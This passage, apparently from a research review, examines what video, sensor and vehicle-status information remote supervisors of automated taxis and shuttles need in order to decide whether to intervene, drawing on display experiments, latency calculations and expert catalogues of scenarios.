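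Mutzenich also looked for sets of questions that the same people tended to answer correctly. The questions fell into four groups (the surroundings, coming hazards, driving actions and other road users) rather than into perception, comprehension and prediction. The four groups accounted for only about 35% of the variation, and 94 people is a small sample for 48 questions. Still, the result suggests that someone who reads a road layout well may be worse at keeping track of other road users, so a single overall score could hide an important weakness.

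A short recording of the moments before the vehicle stopped, which Mutzenich and colleagues suggest for unexpected requests, could also fill gaps in a live picture. It could show whether the van has just pulled up or was already there when the taxi turned into the street, but the supervisor may not have time to watch it.

The supervisor can also use a map. Mutzenich and colleagues cite research on robots in which map-centred displays gave operators a better sense of location, while video-centred ones gave them a better sense of the surroundings. They conclude that a combination would be ideal. A map could show that the street ahead is a dead end before the camera does. But it could also be wrong about a road that closed that morning, so the supervisor needs the video to check it.

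### Distance views from laser scanners

Many automated vehicles carry LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. Software can draw this cloud as seen from above, which restores some of the depth that a camera loses. *Revisiting Direct Control* (Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki, 2026) tested such views in a field experiment with a car-sized vehicle.

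Eighteen people, mostly students with little or no experience of remote driving, drove the vehicle round a course of about 40 by 10 metres in a car park. They had to park, make a tight turn, steer round obstacles and stop at a line. Each person drove the course three times, once with front and side cameras, once with a raised view of the LiDAR points, and once with a front camera picture beside an overhead LiDAR view.

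| Average result | Cameras | LiDAR | Front camera and LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lap time | 149 seconds | 168 seconds | 144 seconds |
| Collisions with obstacles | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Distance from the stop line | 45 cm | 28 cm | 27 cm |
| Usability rating, out of 100 | 65 | 51 | 78 |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 43 | 48 | 35 |

Participants clearly preferred the combined view and rated it significantly more usable than cameras alone or LiDAR alone. Their driving improved less. Lap times and workload differed significantly only between the combined view and LiDAR alone. Kuczma and colleagues conclude that the combined view maximises safety margins, but the number of collisions did not differ significantly between views, and the average was slightly lower with cameras alone.

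The experiment measured only remote driving. Participants knew from the start that they had to steer, so the results do not show whether a LiDAR view helps a supervisor notice trouble. Boker and Lanir came closer to that task in an earlier study, which tested a bird's-eye view on 150 people who watched without driving. They found that the view sometimes made important features harder to detect. Kuczma and colleagues say their results challenge this finding, but both can be right. A view from above helps someone steer between cones, but a person watching for trouble may need details that LiDAR points cannot show, such as the colour of a signal or a police officer's gesture.

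A supervisor might still use a LiDAR view for one part of the decision, judging whether the taxi has enough room to pass the van, but would need the camera picture beside it. The software in this experiment also removed points near the ground, using a height threshold of 20 cm, so a low object might not have appeared at all.

### Feeling where a hazard is

A supervisor looking at one screen can miss what happens on another, so some researchers have tried signals on the skin. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested a vibrating vest on 18 postgraduate students and research staff, using simulations of a car and a drone.

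In the car scenario, the vehicle drove itself for about ten seconds. A sound then signalled a hazard, and up to three of the eight surrounding vehicles drove towards it at 15 metres per second. Participants had four camera views, the vest or both. With the vest alone, the screens were off and vibrations on the back showed where each vehicle was coming from. Participants pressed a key when they were ready, then reported how many vehicles had approached, from where and in what order.

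The published results give participants' own ratings of their awareness and workload, but not the accuracy of their reports. Average awareness scores for the car were 21.3 with the screens, 23.7 with the vest and 25.5 with both. For the drone, they were 16.0 with the screens and 21.5 in both other conditions. Across both vehicles, the vest alone and the combination scored significantly higher than the screens alone. On the understanding part of the score, only the combination was significantly better than the screens.

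The ratings are not strong enough evidence for Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the vest alone is sufficient for awareness of hazards. People who could see nothing of the road rated their awareness higher than people with four camera views, but this may mean only that a vibration gave them a clear answer to the question they expected. Wang and colleagues cite research linking such ratings to confidence, and Linkov and Vanžura report Endsley's warning that low awareness combined with high confidence may be especially dangerous. Workload ratings did not differ significantly between the displays, but with 18 people the experiment was unlikely to detect a difference.

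This study is closer to the supervisor's task than the driving course, because participants watched and did not steer. But a sound announced each hazard, so they did not have to notice it unaided. Every trial contained a hazard, and nobody had to decide whether to intervene. The experiment tested how well people felt they could locate a hazard after the sound had alerted them to it.

The vest also depended on exact simulator data about which vehicles were approaching. On a real road, the vehicle's sensors would have to detect a hazard before the vest could vibrate to direct the supervisor to the right camera. The supervisor's own view of the road matters most when the sensors miss a hazard, because the vest would not vibrate.

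### Delay

Even a perfect picture reaches the supervisor after a delay, and the vehicle keeps moving in the meantime. The distance it travels is its speed multiplied by the delay. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, a vehicle travels about 3.5 metres during a delay of 250 milliseconds, so it is that far beyond the position shown on the screen.

| Delay | Vehicle at 50 km/h | Vehicle at 10 km/h | Stopped vehicle |
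|---|---|---|---|
| 100 milliseconds | 1.4 m | 0.3 m | 0 m |
| 250 milliseconds | 3.5 m | 0.7 m | 0 m |
| 500 milliseconds | 6.9 m | 1.4 m | 0 m |

For a remote driver, an error of 3.5 metres can put the vehicle past a stop line or into a pedestrian crossing. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) lists delay among the main difficulties of remote driving, along with limited situation awareness and too little feedback. Mutzenich and colleagues cite a technology company's view that a picture more than 50 milliseconds old is too outdated for useful interaction. Figures for the network alone leave out the delay added by software and displays. In their car park, Kuczma and colleagues had a video link with a delay of at most 25 milliseconds, but they did not measure the total delay.

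A supervisor deciding whether to help a stopped vehicle can tolerate much more delay. The vehicle is still where the picture shows it, and so are the closed gate and the parked van. Half a second is also short compared with the five or six seconds that Mutzenich's participants needed to choose a direction. A supervisor checking whether the van's driver has gone into a building will almost always see the same thing in a picture from half a second ago as in a live one.

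Other road users keep moving, however. In half a second, a pedestrian walking at 5 km/h covers 0.7 metres, and a car approaching at 50 km/h comes 6.9 metres closer. This matters when the supervisor tells the stopped vehicle to pull out, and the instruction also takes time to reach the vehicle. The risk is smaller if the supervisor decides only that the vehicle should pass the van, and the vehicle uses its own sensors to check the gap and choose when to move.

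When the vehicle is moving, the supervisor's decision time is a bigger obstacle than the delay. A vehicle at 50 km/h travels about 65 metres in 4.65 seconds, the average decision time with the headset, and a delay of 250 milliseconds adds only 3.5 metres. Even with no delay, a supervisor who has just connected could not be expected to prevent a collision two seconds away. Supervisors can be more useful with problems that leave more time to respond, such as a closed road several junctions ahead.

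Delay can also change from moment to moment. If the picture pauses and then catches up, an approaching car seems to stop and jump forward, which makes its speed hard to judge. When the vehicle is stopped on a quiet street, a frozen picture looks the same as a live one, so a supervisor could watch it for a minute and conclude that nothing had changed. A display can prevent this by showing the age of the picture and warning the supervisor when new frames stop arriving.

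## What must the vehicle report about itself and its task?

Even a perfect live picture would not show why an autonomous taxi has stopped behind a delivery van, what it plans to do next or whether its sensors are working. The supervisor has to rely on the vehicle's own reports for this, and those reports may be wrong.

### The reason for the stop

The reason for a stop determines what the supervisor needs to find out next. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 reasons a vehicle might bring itself to a minimal risk condition. Some are failures or sudden changes within the operational design domain, such as a broken sensor, a lost radio link or flash ice. Others arise when the vehicle reaches the limits of that domain, or when something happens that its designers did not consider.

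Suppose three vehicles have stopped at the same roadside. One stopped for heavy rain, one has lost its main power supply and is running on a backup, and in the third a passenger has grabbed the steering wheel. Their forward cameras show similar views. For the first vehicle, the supervisor needs to know whether the rain has passed and is likely to return, and for the second, which functions still work and how long the backup will last. For the third, the supervisor needs a view of the cabin.

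After such a stop, the supervisor can leave the vehicle where it is, return it to traffic or let it "limp" to a safer place with reduced performance. Kröger and Brettin base this choice on a check of the vehicle's health. The display needs to show more than "fault", because a vehicle with a partial failure may be able to reach a lay-by 200 metres away but not finish its trip.

The reason must also be up to date. In the control-centre framework of Wolf and colleagues, the supervisor clears a stopped vehicle to continue once no reason for the stop remains, and the vehicle then follows a path it has calculated itself. The supervisor therefore needs the original reason, some evidence that it no longer applies, and the planned path. A message about heavy rain may be ten minutes old, so it should include a timestamp.

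Kröger and Brettin compiled their list from other sources and their own experience, and worked through only five of the reasons in detail, in two brainstorming sessions. The list is useful for checking whether a set of stop messages has gaps, but it does not show how common each reason is. They also had private cars in mind, so the list covers little of the picking up and dropping off that makes up much of a taxi's day.

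They point out that the stopped vehicle is the main source of data. A power or radio failure can therefore cut off the report when the supervisor needs it, and the control room may have to ask technical services instead. Their sessions also produced cases in which the vehicle would have kept driving in violation of traffic rules or its own design limits. Stop messages would not reveal these cases, because the vehicle would not have stopped.

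*A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations* (Rudin, Lettie and colleagues, 2025) draws on aviation for ways to reduce this risk. It describes two airliner crashes, in 2018 and 2019, in which a flight-control system acted on wrong data from a single sensor. Alerts appeared all over the cockpit, but the crews lacked the information to make sense of them. For driverless vehicles, the review recommends several independent ways for a fault to trigger an alert, a display that clearly states the problem, and occasional manual checks of vehicles that have reported nothing.

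The supervisor doesn't need to see every fault. For example, a sensor may drift slowly while staying within acceptable limits. Rudin and colleagues would leave this to a separate monitoring system, which could have the sensor recalibrated between trips. The supervisor needs to know about the drift only if it affects what the vehicle can do now.

### Movement, plans and passengers

In their study of displays, Wolf and colleagues asked nine people with at least a year's experience of remote operation to rate 57 information elements as irrelevant (0), nice to have (1) or necessary (2). Four rated them for remote assistance and five for remote driving. The table gives the average ratings for remote assistance. The middle column covers the phase in which the vehicle sends a request and the supervisor assesses it, so it is the closest to the decision to intervene.

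| Information element | Vehicle drives itself | Supervisor assesses a request | Supervisor assists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1.75 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| Who controls the vehicle | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| Overall system status | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Vehicle's predicted path | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| Camera inside the vehicle | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Confidence score | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Sensor quality | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
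| Open doors | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Occupied seats | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Explanation of the system's behaviour | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With so few raters, one person can move an average by half a point. Still, the ratings for the predicted path differ clearly by task. The experts thought it nearly essential for giving assistance but only nice to have when assessing a request. That makes sense if the supervisor has already decided to help. A supervisor who is still deciding needs the path earlier, because if it shows the taxi going round the delivery van, that is a good reason not to intervene.

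The supervisor also needs to know who controls the vehicle, since a colleague may already be dealing with it. Rudin and colleagues want the display to also show whether the vehicle has accepted advice and can carry it out. Otherwise, a supervisor who sees a vehicle still stopped after receiving advice cannot tell whether it is waiting for a gap in traffic or has rejected the advice, and may intervene again unnecessarily.

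The experts considered the route, the map and trip information such as the arrival time useful for assistance, with ratings between 1.50 and 1.75. These elements describe the vehicle's trip, while the task objectives that Graf's participants rated so low describe the operator's assignments. A supervisor can use the route to judge whether a blocked street matters or the vehicle was about to turn off anyway.

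Wolf and colleagues compiled 57 elements from more than 60 interfaces for remote operation and for drivers on board. None of the elements shows how long the vehicle has been stationary, which a supervisor who has just connected does not know. Designers of such interfaces had little reason to include a timer, because someone driving a vehicle knows how long it has stood still.

How much passenger information matters seems to depend on the task. In an online study of a prototype display, 36 people rated the inside camera at only 0.56. But they had to guide a vehicle along a street by clicking on the road, and nothing in that task depended on a passenger. A supervisor watching a long stop at a kerb could learn a lot from the doors and seats. An open door suggests that someone is still getting in. If the doors have closed, the seat is occupied and the vehicle still has not moved a minute later,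 boarding no longer explains the stop.

### A test of messages, timers and alerts

Bogg and Birrell tested several of these reports together in their fleet-monitoring simulation. The 24 participants were experienced drivers who, according to Coventry University, had done little monitoring. Each completed four 15-minute trials, one each with three, five, seven and nine vehicles. Each vehicle appeared as a recorded video of a drive through a simulated Coventry, and a single 50-inch screen showed the whole fleet.

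The vehicles stopped for about 20 seconds on average, mostly for ordinary reasons. About once every ten minutes, each vehicle made a longer stop, averaging 51 seconds, that Bogg and Birrell designed to prompt an intervention. In some of these stops, the vehicle sent a request for help. In others, it was blocked at a junction, remained stopped after the light changed or the traffic ahead moved, or stopped with no reason given.

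Besides the video and the timer, each vehicle had a stop message and a coloured border. The message gave the reason for the stop, such as "Stopped At Traffic Lights", and added a few words if the vehicle might need assistance or definitely did. A green border meant that the vehicle had not stopped, amber that it had stopped, probably temporarily, and red that it could not determine whether it could move again.

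Bogg and Birrell tested the amber alert by removing it from one vehicle's final stop in each trial. The vehicle's border normally turned amber after ten seconds, but in these stops it did not change, even though the vehicle stood for much longer. Half of these stops were designed to prompt an intervention and half were ordinary. The researchers compared them with stops of similar length that had the alert.

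Participants intervened significantly more often without the alert, both in stops designed to prompt an intervention (p = 0.004) and in ordinary stops (p = 0.002).

Bogg and Birrell then examined all the unneeded interventions in the experiment:

| Reason for the stop | Share of unneeded interventions | Average length of stop |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger getting in or out | 53.7% | 45.2 seconds |
| Traffic lights | 22.4% | 21.0 seconds |
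| Congestion | 17.4% | 21.7 seconds |
| Pedestrians on the road | 6.4% | 12.3 seconds |

The vehicle's message affected participants' decisions even more than the length of the stop did. Participants intervened 92% of the time when the vehicle asked them to and refrained 94% of the time when it did not.

### Did participants feel a pull towards action?

Bogg and Birrell explain the results with two psychological effects. The Zeigarnik effect is the tension people feel about something unfinished, in this case a vehicle that has stopped and not moved on. Action bias is a preference for acting over waiting. On this account, the amber border relieved the pressure to act by making the vehicle seem aware of its situation.

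Some evidence fits the idea that waiting makes supervisors uncomfortable. In Bogg and Birrell's *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), which reports the main results of the same experiment, people who supervised only three vehicles tended to intervene needlessly, though this behaviour also has simpler explanations.

Participants may have intervened more often without the amber alert because of what they were told it meant. Bogg and Birrell describe amber as drawing attention to a vehicle at greater risk of being stuck, but they told participants that it meant a stop was probably temporary. Anyone who followed these instructions had a good reason to wait when amber appeared, but not when it was absent. That could explain the difference even if participants felt no urge to act.

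Participants may also have taken the unchanged border for a fault, especially at the end of a trial, when they had come to expect amber. The border presumably stayed green, the colour for a vehicle that had not stopped, while the timer beside it kept counting. Participants saw the same contradiction during the first ten seconds of an ordinary stop, but here it lasted much longer. A careful supervisor might well have called for help because of it.

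The correlation between the length of a stop and the chance of an intervention (r = 0.828) is weak evidence of growing pressure, because a longer stop also gives people more time to intervene. If a participant had a constant 1% chance of intervening each second, the chance of an intervention would be about 18% in a 20-second stop and about 40% in a 50-second stop, even though the participant did not grow more impatient.

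The length of a stop was also a useful clue. Stops designed to prompt an intervention averaged 51 seconds, compared with 19 for ordinary stops. It was therefore reasonable for a participant to become more suspicious as the timer ran, even if that suspicion was sometimes wrong.

The passenger stops accounted for more than half of the unneeded interventions, but this may be partly because they lasted about twice as long as stops at lights or in congestion. Better information about the passengers might also have helped. To find out, researchers would have to compare passenger stops of the same length with and without updates such as "passenger boarding" and "door closed". They could also spread the stops without an alert throughout each trial.

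Action bias may still have contributed, but the experiment cannot separate it from these other causes. There is stronger evidence that people who have learned to expect a signal will react to its absence. A designer who uses such an alert has to make sure that it doesn't fail unnoticed.

### When supervisors follow the vehicle's message

The 92% and 94% figures suggest that participants mostly did what the message implied, but they do not measure how often participants were right. Some stops designed to prompt an intervention came without a request, so a participant who did not intervene in one of them counted towards the 94% despite missing a vehicle that needed help.

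Suppose that vehicles in service stop 100 times and need help at 10 of those stops. They request help at 8 of those 10, and also at 4 of the 90 stops they would resolve themselves. Suppose also that supervisors respond at the rates in the experiment, intervening in 92% of stops with a request and 6% of those without.

| Type of stop | Stops | Supervisor intervenes | Supervisor holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
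| Needs help and asks | 8 | 7.4 | 0.6 |
| Needs help but does not ask | 2 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Does not need help but asks | 4 | 3.7 | 0.3 |
| Does not need help and does not ask | 86 | 5.2 | 80.8 |

The supervisors make about 7.5 needed interventions and 8.8 unneeded ones, and miss about 2.5 vehicles that need help. Some of these errors come from the vehicle and some are the supervisors' own. Three-quarters of the misses occur because the vehicle did not ask for help. If it asked in only 5 of the 10 cases that need help, needed interventions would fall to 4.9.

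Always obeying the message would do better in this example, with 8 needed interventions and only 4 unneeded ones. A human supervisor improves on that rule only by noticing when the message is wrong, which requires information from outside the message, such as a view of the queue or the van's driver.

The example probably underestimates how often supervisors would help the two vehicles that need help but do not ask. It applies the same 6% intervention rate to all stops without a request, but a vehicle that stands through several green phases would attract more attention than one waiting at a red light. If supervisors noticed one of the two, they would make about 8.4 needed interventions. Bogg and Birrell's published figures do not separate these cases, although they matter most for judging whether a supervisor adds anything.

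### Displays for takeover requests

A vehicle that requests help can send more than a line of text. Graf tested a display designed for such requests on 18 people, none of whom had taken over a driverless vehicle remotely before. They watched recorded street scenes in which an obstacle or a road closure had stopped the vehicle and, with no time limit, pressed a button when they understood the situation well enough to take control.

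In half of the scenes, participants had only the camera view. In the others, they also had a display that highlighted the obstacle and showed the vehicle's speed, charge and communication delay. A touchscreen below it showed a LiDAR view, a map, the vehicle's destination and the predicted paths of other road users.

| Average result | Camera view only | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 31% | 51% |
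| Time before taking over | 17 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 54 | 52 |

The display improved participants' understanding but doubled the time they took. Workload did not differ significantly. Part of the improvement may come from looking for longer. Graf found that people who spent longer with the display also understood more, by about half a percentage point per second. At that rate, the additional 18 seconds would correspond to about 9 of the 20 percentage points gained. Graf estimates that an average operator would need up to 50 seconds to answer 60% of the questions correctly.

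Half a minute may be worth it for a better decision when the vehicle is parked safely at the kerb, but it is less acceptable if an ambulance is waiting behind. Graf's participants said that the highlighted obstacle, the predicted paths and the LiDAR view helped, but that the map was too prominent. They wanted to know more about the vehicle's initial state and how dangerous the situation was. A smaller display might therefore keep much of the benefit and take less time to read, though Graf did not compare the parts separately.

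In a second experiment, Graf tried the simpler approach of marking whatever had caused the request. The software assigns each part of the camera picture to a class, such as road or sky, then generates an artificial picture from those classes and compares it with the original. If it has mistaken traffic cones for something else, the two pictures differ where the cones are, and a warning symbol appears there on the supervisor's screen. The software ignores harmless mistakes, such as a bridge classified as sky.

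Fifteen people watched a simulated vehicle approach roadworks at a junction. After seven seconds of viewing, average awareness was 40% with the symbols and 10% without them. After ten seconds, it was 80% with them and about 38% without. These differences are large, but each average comes from only four or five people. The symbols also pointed out what had triggered the request, which participants had been asked to find. Graf used a single scene with a symbol close to each hazard, so the results cannot show what people would do if a symbol were in the wrong place or the real problem had no symbol.

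Graf chose seven seconds because Kuhn and colleagues had previously predicted a driving system's failures up to seven seconds ahead, with more than 80% accuracy. Seven seconds is far less than the 35 seconds that people took with the first display, so it matters whether the vehicle could give warning sooner.

Rudin and colleagues cite a study of pilots by Hoffman, Perret and Zeghal that illustrates the trade-off. Pilots in a simulator were warned of a possible collision either six or ten minutes ahead. They could resolve every situation with either warning, but preferred ten minutes because they could spend up to four of them watching whether the other aircraft would give way. Hoffman and colleagues also noted that warning too early could cause too many false alarms. The same problem arises over seconds when a taxi approaches the delivery van. If the taxi asks for help as soon as it detects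 the van, the van may drive off before the supervisor has understood the scene.

### Confidence scores and explanations

A driving system can also report how confident it is or explain what it is doing. A confidence score is the system's estimate of how likely it is to be right. The score is useful only if it matches how often the system is right, so a system reporting 90% should be right about nine times out of ten. A system that mistakes exhaust smoke for a solid object may still report high confidence.

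In Wolf and colleagues' display study, the four experts who considered remote assistance saw little need for confidence or explanations, rating them at 0.75 and 0.50 in every phase. The five who considered remote driving rated both higher for the moment of taking over, giving confidence 1.20 and explanations 1.40. This may reflect a real difference between the two jobs, but with groups this small it could also be chance.

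The experts rated only what a display should show permanently, so they did not rate stop messages that appear with a request and then disappear. Their low score for explanations therefore does not contradict Bogg and Birrell, whose participants mostly said they valued the vehicle's messages and used them to decide.

Expert ratings and participants' praise cannot show whether such information makes supervisors rely on the vehicle too much. Graf cites studies of adaptive cruise control in which displaying the system's uncertainty showed promise for improving drivers' trust and acceptance. But more trust helps only when the system is right. To measure overreliance, researchers would have to include false explanations and misplaced confidence in the vehicle's messages, then count how often supervisors went along with them. Neither Bogg and Birrell nor Graf reports such a test, but participants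 followed the vehicle's messages at high rates, which is a reason to run one.

Bogg and Birrell suggest that the vehicle should confirm when everything is going as expected and send no message when it is unsure. Confirmation is sensible, especially for slow passenger stops, but silence is risky because it can also mean that the connection has failed or that the system has not noticed a problem. Participants responded to 92% of explicit requests, which is a good reason for the vehicle to report its uncertainty directly.

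Rudin and colleagues propose showing the recommended procedure alongside the problem, as aircraft displays do. This would help a supervisor who has forgotten the procedure, but if the vehicle has misdiagnosed the problem, it will probably recommend the wrong procedure too.

Supervisors can guard against this more easily if they can check a report against the video. Suppose the taxi reports "waiting for the vehicle ahead to move" and marks the delivery van. A supervisor who has seen the van's driver go into a building can recognise the mistake at once. If the taxi reported only that it was 95% confident in its plan, the supervisor would have a reason to keep waiting and no way to discover that the plan was wrong.

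## How do information needs change with the driving situation?

An autonomous vehicle should wait for the vehicle ahead to move in a queue at traffic lights, but not behind an empty delivery van, so the supervisor needs different information in each case. Several research groups have listed situations in which a driverless vehicle might need help, and their lists give some idea of how widely these information needs vary.

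### Catalogues of situations

*Human-Centred Classification of Remote Operation Intervention Scenarios for Automated Vehicles* (Medojevic, Bogg and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 13 safety experts at the National Exhibition Centre in Birmingham, England, the site of a Level 4 shuttle project. They worked in traffic safety, bus driving, event management and marshalling, and had three to nine years' relevant experience. In two group sessions of about an hour each, they described events that could trouble the shuttle and marked them on a map of its route. The researchers chose this method because local staff often prevent the accidents they foresee, so those dangers never appear in crash records.

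The sessions produced 105 scenarios with four sources of disturbance: animals, objects, other road users and "local control". Local control means orders from the venue, which often changes road layouts, reverses traffic flows and closes routes for events. The venue may also suspend all transport when a member of the royal family arrives at Birmingham Airport.

Medojevic and colleagues also classified each scenario by what it demands of the vehicle. A perception challenge makes something hard to detect, a manoeuvre challenge makes it hard to move safely, and a decision challenge concerns the choice of route or strategy.

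| Challenges to the vehicle | Scenarios | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and manoeuvre | 42 | Carpet rolls lie on the roadway |
| All three | 28 | A forklift drives on the wrong side of the road |
| Only one | 18 | The venue's control centre issues an order |
| Perception and decision | 15 | Staff and signs send traffic through car parks |
| Manoeuvre and decision | 2 | None given |

The researchers call a scenario complex if it combines at least two challenges. Of the 105 scenarios, 87 are complex and 92 involve perception. These figures count the situations that experts thought of, not how often they happen.

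This complexity also refers to how hard a scenario is for the vehicle, which may differ from how hard it is for the supervisor. The carpet rolls count as complex, but a person can recognise them at a glance. The seven scenarios with only a decision challenge are in the simplest group, but they come from venue control, and a supervisor may not be able to tell from any camera that a closure has been ordered.

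The list has gaps. Each expert attended only one session, so the interviews may have missed seasonal problems, and the researchers did not formally check whether more interviews would have added new scenarios. An exhibition centre probably has more stray carpet and forklifts than a city street.

Earlier catalogues have a different emphasis. *Toward the Design of a Tele-assistance User Interface for Autonomous Vehicles* (Tener and Lanir, 2023) draws on interviews with 14 experts in remote operation, who had about 20 years' experience on average. The experts mentioned road obstacles most often (40 times), followed by problems with road infrastructure (35), technical faults (32) and weather (22). More specific problems included joining busy traffic (11), failed traffic lights (8), roadworks (8), law enforcement (6) and passengers (6). *Investigating intervention road scenarios for teleoperation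 of autonomous vehicles* (Tener and Lanir, 2024) compiles a fuller set of use cases, also from interviews with 14 experts.

Kettwich, Schrank and colleagues (2021) proposed a system for sorting more than 150 scenarios by whether they concerned the vehicle, the remote workstation, the people involved or the environment. The same team's *A Helping Human Hand* (2022) lists 74 scenarios, collected by observing public transport control centres and interviewing safety operators of automated vehicles. Fifteen of the 74 are classed as interactions with passengers, including quarrels, misuse of the intercom and luggage stuck in the doors, whereas the NEC classification has no category for passengers.

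The differences probably arise because the researchers asked different groups of people. Marshals watch traffic from outside the vehicle, specialists in remote operation know how the equipment fails, and control-centre staff talk to passengers. A designer who used only one catalogue would leave out information that another group considers routine.

TRL, the British transport research company where Kalaiyarasan and colleagues carried out their study, instead started from types of service and rated the risk of each before any safeguards. Guiding a delivery robot on a pavement was rated green, rerouting a vehicle round an obstruction amber, and remotely driving through complex areas outside the operational design domain red. A very small team devised the ratings and did not test them extensively. But the framework also covers how long a vehicle can safely remain without help, a useful question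 that the lists of scenarios mostly leave out.

These sources all cover when to help in more depth than when to wait. In Tener and Lanir's *Devising a High-Level Command Language for the Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), 17 people, most of them experienced remote operators, considered ten road scenarios. They suggested taking manual control 72 times and telling the vehicle to continue 51 times, but waiting only 12 times. The researchers asked which commands would solve each scenario, so participants had little reason to suggest leaving the vehicle alone.

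### The fact that decides

For each of eight common situations, the table below gives a fact that would help a supervisor decide whether to wait or intervene. "Experiment" means that participants saw stops of this kind and decided whether to intervene. "Expert judgement" means that specialists described the situation or its information needs. "Incidents" means that similar problems have occurred on public roads.

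| Situation | What the supervisor sees first | Deciding fact | Where it can come from | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | Green light, vehicle not moving | Is there room beyond the junction, and has the system registered the green? | Vehicle's reason for stopping, higher camera view, roadside camera | Experiment |
| Congestion | Stationary vehicle ahead | Is the queue clearing, or is the road closed? | Traffic data, other fleet vehicles, local control centre | Experiment |
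| Passenger stop | Vehicle standing at the kerb | Is someone still getting in or out? | Door and seat sensors, cabin camera, intercom | Experiment |
| Blocked lane | Parked vehicle or object ahead | Will it move soon, and may the vehicle go round it? | Video, planned path, local traffic rules | Expert judgement |
| Roadworks with hand signals | Worker facing the vehicle | Is the worker holding the vehicle back or waving it on? | A few seconds of sharp video | Experiment in part |
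| Emergency vehicle | Flashing lights, or nothing unusual | Is the vehicle in the crew's way? | Rear and side views, outside sound, emergency services | Expert judgement, incidents |
| Failed traffic signal | Dark signal, vehicle waiting | Has the system recognised the failure, and is anyone directing traffic? | Signal's label in the system, outage notices, side views | Expert judgement, incidents |
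| Sensor fault | Clear road, vehicle not moving | What can the vehicle still do safely? | Health report, other sensors, technical services | Expert judgement |

The experimental evidence for the first three rows comes from Bogg and Birrell. Their participants intervened needlessly at all three kinds of stop, most often when passengers were getting in or out, which shows that such stops are easy to misjudge. Bogg and Birrell did not test whether the facts in the table would have prevented these mistakes. Those facts are inferences from participants' comments and the design of the stops.

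The roadworks row rests partly on Mutzenich's headset experiment, which tested how well people read such scenes but not whether they would wait.

A supervisor sometimes needs much less than a full picture of the surroundings. Shi and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that stops because it has mistaken a shadow or a road marking for an obstacle, and only needs to be told whether it can drive over it. In a similar case, one of Tener and Lanir's ten scenarios, the vehicle had come to a street covered in tiles. Nothing was really in the way, so participants most often suggested continuing. A clear close-up would show most of what the supervisor needs to see, though the supervisor should still check that nobody has stepped in front of the vehicle.

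### When a few more seconds are enough

Suppose a taxi stops at roadworks where traffic from both directions shares one lane. A worker stands in front of the taxi with an arm raised. The supervisor cannot tell from a single frame whether the worker is stopping the taxi or starting to wave it through, because the arm can be in the same position during both gestures.

The supervisor can usually tell from a few seconds of movement whether the taxi should be waiting. If the worker's arm stays up and cars come through from the other direction, the taxi is right to wait. If the worker waves towards the open lane and the taxi still doesn't move, it has probably not interpreted the signal correctly, and the supervisor should help.

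Waiting helps a remote supervisor only if the video is clear enough to show what is happening. One participant in *Devising a High-Level Command Language* wanted to zoom in on a police officer to understand the gestures, and another wanted to hear what was happening around the vehicle. The researchers could not test how well participants read such gestures because the simulation software could not show an officer directing traffic by hand.

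The supervisor may also connect too late to see the worker's signal. If the worker waved ten seconds earlier and then lowered their arm, the live video shows only a worker looking at a stationary taxi. A short recording from before the connection would then be more useful than waiting longer.

Waiting can also resolve a deadlock between drivers. *A Helping Human Hand* describes several vehicles reaching a junction at the same time, with no sign showing who has priority. The remote operator lets the automated vehicle go only if the other road users don't resolve the deadlock first. This is one of the few catalogue entries that include a reason to wait.

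### When the answer is out of sight

Suppose the NEC shuttle is stopped in a queue behind a coach. The traffic may be heavy because an exhibition has just closed. Staff further ahead may be sending vehicles through the car parks, which the venue does in heavy congestion to make room for a longer queue. Or the control centre may have suspended all transport for a royal visit.

The forward camera shows the back of the coach in each case, and another minute of video would show the same thing. But the supervisor should respond differently to each. In ordinary traffic, the shuttle can wait. If staff are diverting vehicles, it may need permission to leave its planned route. If the venue has suspended transport, the supervisor should follow the control centre's instructions and tell the passengers what is happening. A supervisor who guessed that the coach had broken down and sent the shuttle round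 it might send the shuttle into a closed area.

Whether to intervene therefore depends on what the control centre has ordered. Medojevic and colleagues found no direct communication between the venue's control staff and automated vehicles, so the vehicle or its remote operator has to interpret temporary signs and route changes. A short on-screen message from the control centre listing closed roads and their reopening times would be more useful to the supervisor here than another camera.

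A city usually has no single control centre with information on the cause of every queue, so the supervisor might use traffic data or the view from another of the company's vehicles further along the road. Several of Tener and Lanir's participants suggested that police officers could use an app to send instructions to an automated vehicle or its remote operator. This would spare the supervisor from interpreting the officers' gestures, but only if officers had the app with them and the system could verify who had sent the instruction.

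### Speed and road type

The speed of surrounding traffic affects how long a stopped vehicle can safely stay where it is. A car on a motorway at 110 km/h covers about 31 metres a second, more than four times as far as a car at the 15 mph limit on part of the NEC route. The motorway driver has less time to notice a stopped vehicle, and a collision would do more harm.

Kröger and Brettin compare stops on motorways with stops on urban and rural roads. Their comparison suggests different priorities for the supervisor:

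| Where the vehicle has stopped | How urgent the decision is | What the supervisor needs to know first |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway lane | Very urgent | Can the vehicle continue, or at least reach the hard shoulder? |
| Motorway hard shoulder | Usually less urgent | Is rejoining fast traffic more dangerous than staying? |
| Urban or rural lane | Urgent, but less so than on a motorway | Can the vehicle move slowly to the side? |
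| Side of an urban or rural road | Usually least urgent | Has the cause gone, or should someone collect the vehicle? |

A vehicle that is working again may still be better off on the hard shoulder, because rejoining the road means accelerating into fast traffic. A "ready to continue" status describes only the vehicle's condition, so the supervisor also needs a rear view and the speed of approaching vehicles to judge the danger of rejoining.

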